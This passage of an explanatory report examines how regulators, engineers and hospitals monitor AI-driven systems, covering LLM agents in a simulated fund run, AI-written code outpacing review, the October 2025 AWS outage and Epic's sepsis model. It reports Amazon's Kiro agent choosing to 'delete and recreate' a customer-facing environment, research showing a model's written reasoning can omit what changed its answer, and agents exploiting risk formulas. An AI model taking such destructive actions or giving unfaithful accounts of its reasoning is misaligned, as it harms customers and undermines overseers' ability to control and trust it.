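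Both results can be true. If all 130 authorities answered the question, 24 per cent is about 31, more than the total number of responses to the Financial Stability Board. The Cambridge sample includes many smaller and poorer countries, whose regulators often have less money for surveys. The surveys may also have measured different things. The Financial Stability Board counted research with public sources and subscriptions to private databases, among other methods, as gathering data. An authority that uses only these two methods might tell another researcher that it doesn't collect data. Timing doesn't explain the difference, since the survey with the lower figure came second. For a bank that operates worldwide, the Cambridge figure is more informative, because trouble can start in a country whose regulator has not asked about AI.

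The Cambridge survey also found that many firms depend on the same suppliers. OpenAI provides models to 76 per cent of the financial firms in the sample, Google to 57 per cent and Anthropic to 35 per cent. Many firms use more than one. The three largest cloud providers serve more than 80 per cent of the firms. This concentration worried 43 per cent of the regulators and 28 per cent of the firms. Among the regulators, 48 per cent use OpenAI's models themselves. A regulator that checks firms with the same model the firms use may make the same mistakes.

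These percentages count users but don't measure how much a bank would suffer if a supplier failed. A bank can manage for a day without a model that drafts emails, but it may not manage without one that approves payments. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that firms seemed to make only limited use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or code, for critical functions. Firms have since gone further in at least one respect, with 52 per cent of financial firms in the Cambridge survey at least piloting AI agents.

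### Simulated investors in a run

Few authorities measure how AI traders behave together, so some economists have simulated it. *Ex Machina*, a paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues published in the European Central Bank's working paper series, replaces the human investors in a standard mutual fund model with AI agents. Each investor decides whether to withdraw money early or wait until the fund's investment matures. If many withdraw early, the fund has to sell assets that are hard to sell quickly, and the investors who stayed bear the loss. An investor may therefore leave a sound fund only because others might withdraw.

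According to the theory, everyone should withdraw when the investment is poor and stay when it is good. In between, each investor does best by doing what the others do, so either outcome can sustain itself. The researchers compared agents based on large language models with agents that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after every result. It usually takes the action with the higher score and occasionally tries the other.

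| Condition | Theory | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the investment known, middling quality | All withdraw or all stay | All switch together at a sharp cut-off | Some withdraw and some stay |
| Risk of default added, same average return | No change | Withdraw too often, even from good investments | Almost no change |
| Each investor sees a slightly different signal of quality | Withdraw below a cut-off | Some keep withdrawing when all would do better to stay | Withdraw close to the predicted cut-off |

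Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning agents' excessive withdrawals to the "hot stove effect", named after someone who touches a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves. Suppose withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, when there is a default, for an average of 1.35. An agent starts with the correct estimate of 1.35 for staying and moves it halfway towards each new result. A single default lowers the estimate to 0.675, below the 1 it gets for withdrawing. The agent then withdraws, and its estimate stays too low until it happens to try staying again. If other agents are withdrawing by then, staying may really have become the worse choice.

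The language models calculated average returns and so mostly ignored the risk of default. They had trouble predicting one another. Models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and each acted sensibly on its own prediction. They coordinated better when each received a slightly different signal about the investment, because the signals gave them a similar basis for predicting what others would do.

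The researchers found these beliefs in the reasoning that the models wrote before deciding. Regulators might want to check the written reasoning of real trading agents in the same way, if firms keep it. It isn't a full record of why a model made a decision, though. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out something in the prompt that changed its answer.

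The experiment supports the claim that the type of AI matters, since the agents faced the same decision and behaved differently, but it is not a forecast. The agents were fully autonomous, as the ECB points out, whereas a fund manager might overrule a program that tried to withdraw everything. Real investors can also borrow, hedge, call one another or wait for a central bank to step in. Nobody knows what share of real money each type of agent controls, and newer models may behave differently. A simulation with the wrong mix of agents could predict a run where none would happen, or miss one.

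### Asymmetric understanding

In the simulation, researchers could stop the agents and read their reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier considers markets in which people may be unable to understand the agents at all. He wrote the paper for the annual meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August.

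Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side knows something the other does not. The seller of a used car may know that its gearbox is failing, but the buyer understands what a failing gearbox is and can pay a mechanic to check. Brunnermeier's "asymmetric understanding" goes further, because an AI agent may decide using categories that have no human equivalent. Engineers can record everything that happens inside the model and still be unable to turn the record into a reliable explanation. Meanwhile, the agent may have learned from vast amounts of human writing how people think and respond. If people cannot express the agent's goals in their own terms, they cannot check from outside whether it is pursuing the goals they gave it.

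Brunnermeier expects this to make prices harder to interpret. When a bank's shares fall today, its regulator may infer that investors have found something wrong with its loans. If agents sold the shares for reasons that nobody could state, the regulator would learn less from the fall. Traders' agents might also predict a central bank's decisions better than the central bank could predict theirs.

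He proposes segmented markets that preserve a human fallback, so that some trading could continue if people had to shut the agents out. As in Simon's argument for modules, trouble in one segment would have fewer ways to reach the others. But buyers in one segment could not easily help when sellers overwhelmed another. In Menkveld and Yueshen's account of the flash crash, the link between futures and shares was useful, and the danger came when it broke. Each segment would therefore need enough committed buyers of its own.

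Brunnermeier also wants simpler and stricter rules. Suppose a rule lets a bank borrow more when a formula rates its assets as safe. An AI agent told to increase profits could search thousands of combinations of assets for ones that the formula rates as safer than they are. A flat limit on borrowing gives the agent far less to exploit, though it treats cautious and reckless banks alike. He expects central banks to lose the benefit of being deliberately vague about when they will intervene. An agent might find the pattern behind vague statements, but it could not predict a random choice.

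Brunnermeier calls these ideas speculative and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks. He also accepts that explainability is a matter of degree. One objection to his argument is that regulators have never fully understood traders, as Sarao's case shows. Another is that opacity may not be the main problem. The Q-learning agents in the ECB simulation were simple programs whose scores anyone could read, yet as a group they caused needless runs. I find the proposal for blunter rules the most convincing part, because such rules would still help if people could understand the agents but not the market they create together.

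### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. A kill switch cancels a firm's orders or shuts down its trading program. Brunnermeier considers both "partly an illusion" in markets where people do not understand the agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has shown more interest in them as safeguards. Experience with earlier automated trading gives some support to both views.

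The best evidence for circuit breakers is the five-second pause in E-Mini trading in 2010, after which the price stopped falling. The pause was automatic, and the exchange did not need to know who was selling or why. This makes a circuit breaker the kind of blunt rule that Brunnermeier favours elsewhere. US exchanges extended circuit breakers to individual shares within weeks of the crash.

Trading pauses can also spread trouble. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. The halts made it harder for traders to keep the funds' prices in line with the shares the funds held. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed them twice in four days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many investors seem to have sold early because they feared being locked in.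 AI agents could learn to sell early faster, since exchanges publish the thresholds that trigger a halt.

Kill switches depend more on human understanding, because someone has to recognise that a program is faulty and know what to turn off. Over several days from 27 July 2012, the US broker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth began to send out unintended orders. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff did not generally read them. While the unintended orders were going out, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers faulty too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

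Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. That ability would have helped Knight Capital once somebody understood what was happening, but cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm still holds whatever its program has bought. If hundreds of firms used agents built on the same model and all switched them off together, the market might lose most of its buyers, much as it did in 2010 when automated firms withdrew. Regulators could reduce this danger by finding out beforehand which firms would stop at the same time, but few now try to.

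### AI for the regulators

AI may also help regulators see more. Brunnermeier lists several ways, including better estimates of current economic conditions from scattered data, more consistent supervision and quicker analysis during a crisis. The audit trail recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day, and no team of people could search them all for another trader like Sarao. A program could search them for large orders that a trader repeatedly cancels just before they would trade, then pass a few hundred cases to human investigators.

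In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 31 per cent of regulators were testing or using AI for market surveillance and detecting misconduct, and 27 per cent for supervising banks' controls against money laundering. But 48 per cent were still exploring AI or not using it at all, and nearly as many lacked trained staff. These figures show how many regulators are trying AI, but there is little evidence yet of results, and 63 per cent found it hard to measure what AI was worth to them.

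How much AI helps regulators will depend on what the records contain. If the audit trail had covered futures, using AI to search it could plausibly have shortened the five years it took to charge Sarao. AI would have been less useful against Archegos, because the trail records orders for shares and options but not the swaps the firm used to make its bets.

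## Software and cloud services: AI-written code and the people who run it

Software engineers can often add a new kind of record in an afternoon, because their company owns the programs they watch, while a financial regulator may wait years for one. They can also replace a faulty program within minutes and try to repeat its failure on a test machine. All of this helps them keep up with a growing system. But software changes much faster than a power grid or an aircraft, and AI now writes a lot of it.

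### Following one request

A large online service consists of many programs that call one another over a network. Engineers monitor them with metrics, logs and traces. To make a trace, the first program to receive a request gives it an identification number. Each program passes the number on and records when its own part began and how long it took.

Suppose a shopper presses "pay" and waits 2.3 seconds. The trace looks like this:

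| Program | Called by | Start (ms) | Duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Shopper's phone | 0 | 2,300 |
| Stock | Checkout | 20 | 60 |
| Payment | Checkout | 90 | 2,180 |
| Fraud check | Payment | 110 | 2,100 |
| Customer database, 50 queries | Fraud check | 150 | 40 each |

Checkout spent almost all its time waiting for Payment, which was waiting for the fraud check. The fraud check sent 50 queries to the database one after another, which took 2,000 ms. The database's graph looks normal because each query took 40 ms, which is a normal time. The fraud check's log shows that the shopper has 50 saved addresses and that the program looks up each one separately. An engineer can fix this by changing the program to request all 50 at once. If Payment had not passed on the identification number, the trace would have ended there, and the engineer would know only that Payment was slow.

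Keeping every trace is expensive. This trace has 54 entries, and at 500 bytes an entry, ten million such requests a day would produce 270 gigabytes, so many companies keep only a random sample. If a company keeps one trace in 100 and a fault affects 20 requests, there is an 82 per cent chance that it keeps none of their traces. It could instead wait until each request ends and keep the trace only if the request was slow or failed. That would catch the slow payment but miss a request that quickly charged the wrong amount.

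Alarms also use up engineers' time. If a company has 2,000 alarms and each goes off falsely once every 100 days, its engineers get 20 false alarms a day. Google's 2016 handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* estimates that dealing properly with one incident takes about six hours, so an engineer can handle at most two in a 12-hour shift.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, attributes a failure in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 to conventional automation in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which does not mention AI.

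DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Because the machines behind that name keep changing, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to install the latest list, so the directory stays current even if one fails.

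That night one Enactor became unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its list was newer than the one in use. While it was still working, a second Enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, so it did not stop the Enactor from replacing the new list with its own older one. The second Enactor then deleted that list as obsolete, which left the directory with no addresses for DynamoDB in the region. No Enactor could install another list until engineers intervened.

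The failure began at 23:48 Pacific time. Engineers started investigating at once and identified the directory as the source 50 minutes later, at 00:38. They restored the addresses at 02:25, and all customers could connect again by 02:40.

By then the failure had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software checks each physical server every few minutes, and these checks rely on DynamoDB. Without them, EC2 gradually stopped treating servers as available for new customers. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to re-register so many servers at once that the attempts expired. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies. At 04:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting machines, and by 05:28 the software had re-registered every server.

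New servers then started before their network settings had reached them. This made health checks fail on some load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, even though the machines being checked were healthy. Automation removed those machines from service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. Customers began to see errors at 05:30, but AWS's monitoring did not detect the problem until 06:52. At 09:36 engineers stabilised the load balancers by switching off the automatic removal. AWS says the whole event ended at 14:20, more than 14 hours after it began, although service to the last customers of Redshift, its data analysis service, was not restored until the next morning.

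Some customers depended on Northern Virginia without knowing it. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries with one common type of login, because of what AWS called a defect that sent part of the login check to Northern Virginia. A company that kept all its data in Europe could therefore lose access to it. The company could not have seen this risk in its own traces, which record its calls to AWS but not the calls AWS then makes. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the failure also disabled the messaging app Signal for hours.

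Customers could not open support cases either. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account details sent it wrong responses. The site's designers had prepared only for that system failing to respond.

AWS published its reconstruction quickly, and people were already discussing it on 23 October in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in US-East-1 Region* (2025), an online forum thread. The flash crash took almost five months to explain, but AWS owned nearly all the records it needed and did not have to satisfy an independent investigator.

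### What engineers know about their own systems

*STELLA* (Woods et al., 2017) explains why a fault like this can exist for so long without anyone knowing. The report comes from a workshop where about 20 experts from several companies compared outages. Engineers cannot look directly at a running program, so each builds a mental model of the system from graphs, logs and text on a screen. Every model leaves things out and becomes outdated as colleagues change parts of the system that the engineer does not work on. Engineers often find the errors in their models only during an outage.

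The report uses the term "dark debt" for weaknesses that arise from interactions between parts and stay invisible until something fails. The AWS fault fits, since each Enactor ran as programmed and only an unlikely sequence of events made the combination dangerous. The workshop covered a handful of incidents at companies willing to discuss them, so it shows how mental models fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

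Engineers keep their mental models of the software current partly by reading each other's code. They submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. If AI produces changes faster than people can read them, everyone's mental model could become less accurate.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Merged pull requests per engineer eventually rose to 2.31 times the earlier level. Because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, the researchers attribute a smaller increase to AI, to roughly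 1.5 times the earlier level.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Applied to these totals, the shares above imply that the number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

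The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They also found that AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the review began, so reviewers were not simply approving AI's work without scrutiny. The main problem seems to have been the volume of changes, since the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so other companies may see smaller effects.

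Open-source projects show a similar pattern, but a few very active contributors account for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The difference disappears if each contributor counts equally. Among "fleet operators", who run many AI agents, the review rate was already only about 50 per cent before such agents were in use, and it then fell below 30 per cent.

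*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed, without explicit review, most pull requests that people wrote with AI. Contributors who owned little of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true of changes written without AI. When contributors use AI, those who know a project least may therefore get the fewest checks.

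Much of the extra code produced with AI tools never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that adopting all three generations of AI coding tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In the standard formula, with equal weight on each, doubling the code without adding human work raises output by about 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only about 26 per cent.

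This bottleneck partly protects users, because unreleased code can't cause an outage. But a company can ease the bottleneck by automating review, as did the company in the study by He and colleagues.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate all 535,496 lines of it from Zig into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The translation took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model he used.

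Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others reviewed the change for mistakes. The reviewers were given the change but not the first copy's reasoning. The new code also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting each instance by hand.

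He could not have read everything carefully, because the final change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them all in 11 ten-hour days would have meant about 150 lines a minute. By July, users and staff had found 19 regressions, things that had worked before the translation but broke after it, and the team had fixed them all. In one, an instruction to update a list of files was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished products, so the update ran in the engineers' test version but not in the version users received.

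The rewrite is still evidence that AI-written code doesn't always leave people with less understanding. Sumner kept the old structure, so an engineer who knew where something was in the Zig version could find it in the Rust one. The new version also fixed 128 old bugs. Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed that the Rust version is already in Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool. However, few companies have such thorough tests, and a new feature written by AI has no original to compare it with, as a translation does.

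### Measuring understanding

The usual figures would not show whether Bun's team, or any other, was losing its understanding of its software. Counts of merged pull requests and releases measure output. A team reverts a change only after someone notices the harm and traces it to that change, so a steady number of reverts can mean either that the code is sound or that nobody has found the fault. A silent approval and a careful reading count equally toward the review rate. A service can also run without interruption for months while the people who understand it leave.

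Average diagnosis time can also be misleading. Suppose a team has ten outages. Nine are familiar and take 30 minutes each to diagnose, and one is unfamiliar and takes 130, for an average of 40. With AI, the familiar ones take 10 minutes each, but the unfamiliar one takes 160 because engineers no longer know that part of the system. The average falls to 25 minutes even though the team has become slower at diagnosing the outage where its engineers' skill matters most.

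A company would learn more from practice failures. It can cause a harmless failure without warning its engineers, then time how long they take to diagnose it with and without AI. It can ask them to predict what will happen when a certain program stops, and count how often they are right. It can also record how many outages expose a dependency missing from its diagrams, and what share of its code at least one current employee can explain. An inexpensive first step would be to keep track of which code people no longer review, as He and colleagues recommend.

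### Outages blamed on AI

In early 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AI tools had been involved in at least two AWS outages. In one, according to *The Standard*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes in December 2025, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the brief interruption affected only a tool for viewing costs in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had a human operator's permissions and that AWS began requiring a colleague's approval only after the incidents.

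These accounts are largely compatible, since an agent can take a destructive action that its permissions should have prevented. Amazon is right that a person or a conventional program with those permissions could have done the same damage, but that does not show a person would have chosen to. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Amazon holds the records of what Kiro did and why Amazon's engineers allowed it.

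In March, *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* (Tom's Hardware) described a reported briefing note that linked several incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon's shopping site had recently been disrupted for six hours, which the company attributed to a faulty software deployment. A senior vice president reportedly told staff that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon called the reported meeting a regular weekly review and did not confirm that AI played a role. If the report is accurate, the new rule shows that managers saw a risk in AI-assisted changes, but it does not show that AI caused the six-hour disruption.

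Several large American organisations had outages within a few days in November 2026. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), a personal newsletter, reports that on 13 November the FAA stopped all departures in the United States and Microsoft's email service failed for most of the day. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. In Woodruff's account of the company's initial report, Microsoft had installed a fix in July with a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and the fix had been in use worldwide for more than three months. Woodruff concludes that people wrote and reviewed the failed software in the traditional way. Microsoft's statement about agents does not establish that, because an engineer might have used AI to write the July fix.

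AI may have contributed less directly to other outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency linked outages to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) similarly describes technical staff struggling to fix such flaws and sometimes causing failures. If these accounts are right, AI found flaws faster than people could test the repairs, which would have strained those people even if AI had written none of the code.

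Surveys are weak evidence of how common such failures are. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report that suggests four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. A company that installs thousands of AI-written changes will probably install at least one that causes an outage. To tell whether AI makes outages more likely, we would need to compare outages per thousand changes in AI-written and human-written code.

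### AI that diagnoses outages

AI can also help engineers find faults, but published success rates vary widely. OpenRCA, a test that Junjielong Xu and colleagues published in 2025, contains 335 failures from three companies' systems, with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The best AI system, which used Claude 3.5, correctly diagnosed 11 per cent of them. In IBM's ITBench, also from 2025, agents resolved about 14 per cent of the scenarios that involved keeping services running. The models tested are now several generations old, so current ones may do much better.

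Companies report higher success rates on their own outages. Meta said in 2024 that its system put the responsible code change among its top five suggestions in 42 per cent of past investigations. When AWS announced a diagnostic agent in December 2025, it estimated that the agent had found the cause in more than 86 per cent of the internal cases it handled. AWS sells this agent, and its figure is not comparable with the OpenRCA result because a company's everyday cases may include many that resemble earlier ones.

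AI systems seem to diagnose familiar causes much better than rare ones. Microsoft researchers tested a system called RCACopilot on a year of incidents in an email service. It scored 0.77 out of 1 when every incident counted equally but 0.53 when every type of cause counted equally, so it was worse at diagnosing rare causes. Meta's system has a different limitation. It searches only recent code changes, so it would miss a fault like the one at AWS if the faulty code had been in place for a long time.

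Other faults leave too little evidence for any method. Aoyang Fang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 published diagnostic methods on more realistic simulated failures. On average, the methods' first guess was right 21 per cent of the time, and the best method reached 37 per cent. Gaps in telemetry were one of the main reasons for failure. A better model may extract more information from the available records, but it cannot use traces that the company discarded to save money.

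If AI handles routine outages, engineers will be left with the rare ones and have less practice, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants. They may also have to work without the AI. During the October 2025 outage, AWS engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. A diagnostic agent that depended on DynamoDB in the affected region could have failed too.

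## Hospitals: checking prediction models after they are installed

Most American hospitals now use prediction models, programs that read a patient's electronic record and calculate a risk, such as the chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a model flags a patient who then stays well, the warning may have been false, or it may have led someone to give antibiotics in time. Doctors cannot treat the same patient again without the warning to find out, whereas engineers who doubt an explanation for an outage can often reproduce the fault on a test machine.

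### What a hospital has to observe

To tell these cases apart, a hospital needs to know what score the model gave, what the doctors and nurses did about it, and what happened to the patient. Electronic records usually show that a doctor ordered antibiotics, but not whether the alert was the reason. The hospital also has to notice changes in its patients and its record-keeping, because these can make a model less accurate even if nobody has altered it.

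Suppose a model was trained on data from a period when doctors ordered a lactate blood test only for patients who worried them, so it treats an order for the test as a sign of danger. The hospital then starts ordering the test for everyone in the emergency department, and the model begins to give healthy people high risk scores. This is drift, a change in data or surroundings that makes a model perform differently from when it was tested.

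A change in the patients can have a similar effect because, as with warnings of collapse, a larger share of alerts are false when the condition is rarer. If a model flags 80 per cent of the patients who will develop sepsis and 10 per cent of the rest, and the hospital's sepsis rate falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the share of correct alerts drops from 47 per cent to 14 per cent.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also lists changes in clinical guidelines, workflow and users' behaviour among the possible causes. Its *Request for Public Comment* acknowledges that the usual tests on past data are not designed to predict how a model will behave as these conditions change.

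Outcomes can also take a long time to arrive. A hospital that predicts 30-day survival has to wait a month to learn whether a prediction was right. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well the same scores predict five-day survival, as an early warning. This finds problems sooner but could miss one that affects only later deaths.

### The Epic sepsis model

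In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

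Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At a score within the range Epic recommended for alerts, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 per cent of the total) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent). About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not already received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to look into 38 flagged stays to find each one.

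The Michigan team also calculated the model's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Part of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers thought didn't show precisely enough whether and when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could simply mean a doctor already suspected an infection.

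At other hospitals, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore could not rely on another hospital's test of the model.

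Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic can train it on each hospital's own records (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The first large test at several health systems came more than three years later. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the systems, they chose the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

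| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better at all four sites than the old one, whose AUC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But if Michigan used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The last column shows patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour, before the laboratory had returned a blood count. Epic advises against using scores from that period. If we count those patients as missed, the Michigan setting catches about 42 per cent of cases.

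Staff would also still get many false alarms. They would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts in all for each one that came in the 12 hours before sepsis.

These results may overstate the new version's performance, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert could prompt a doctor to order them, making the patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after installation, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not test whether the model saved lives.

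Hospitals had used the first version for about three years before the Michigan results appeared. Researchers at a customer's hospital, not the supplier, publicly identified the problem. In August 2025, four years later, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### When success looks like failure

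Even a hospital that tests its model carefully can misread the result. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the 60 from deteriorating, so 30 patients deteriorate. The model's apparent precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, falls from 60 per cent to 30 per cent, although the model is unchanged and has helped 30 people.

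Now suppose that at a second hospital, drift has halved the model's real precision and staff ignore its alerts. Of the 100 patients it flags, 30 would deteriorate without treatment, and 30 do. Both hospitals therefore have the same figures. If the first hospital concludes that its model has failed, it may switch off a working model or retrain it on the new records. Patients like these often stay well in those records because they were treated, so the retrained model may stop flagging people who need treatment.

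In a simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), a model's apparent precision was about 65 per cent too low when the model raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points.

Conversely, a harmful model can look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

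Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. If the hospital stops treating the second group, only 30 of them survive, and the 20 extra deaths raise the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.70.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match what happens, so that 20 per cent of the patients given a 20 per cent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple case, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it has not changed any outcomes and so is useless for deciding on treatment. Steady accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model helps patients.

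### Finding out what would have happened

A hospital can measure a model's real precision by hiding its alerts for some patients, chosen at random. In the example with 60 per cent precision, it would need to hide about 92 alerts to estimate the precision to within 10 percentage points. About 28 of those patients would have stayed well if staff had seen the alert, but would deteriorate without it. The hospital would have to repeat this whenever it wanted to check for drift.

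Hiding alerts is easier to justify when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Ansari and colleagues warn that once staff rely on the model, hiding an alert may endanger a patient or unfairly reduce their care. The hospitals that tested Epic's second version could not run both versions silently for comparison because they depended on the alerts for patient care.

Hospitals can also introduce the model in one ward after another, in random order, and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting. This shows whether patients do better with the model, which a precision figure cannot show. The ethical problem is that some patients wait for a tool that may help them, while others get one that may not be safe. The comparison ends once every ward has the model, so it can't detect later drift.

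*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a January 2026 review, found only a handful of trials that randomised groups of patients or the order in which sites started using a model. Many studies compared results before and after installation, so they could not separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes. The review also reports that many AI warning systems did not reduce deaths and that some may have lengthened stays in intensive care.

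A hospital can also estimate what would have happened without the model, and it can do so without hiding anything. Ansari and colleagues' method estimates how many cases the model prevented from two figures: how much a treatment reduces a patient's risk, and the change in the number of patients treated. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 30 of them deteriorate, and the hospital estimates that treatment prompted by the model prevented another 30 cases. If the estimate is right, the model's true precision is 60 per cent, because 60 of the 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without that treatment. If the hospital wrongly estimates that treatment prevented only 10 cases, it gets 40 per cent.

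Such mistakes are easy to make because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a treatment can look less effective than it is unless the records show everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. Nobody can test from the records alone whether they do. The method worked well in simulations, but Ansari and colleagues have not shown that it works in a real hospital. It also handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it does not yet suit a sepsis model that calculates a new score every 15 minutes.

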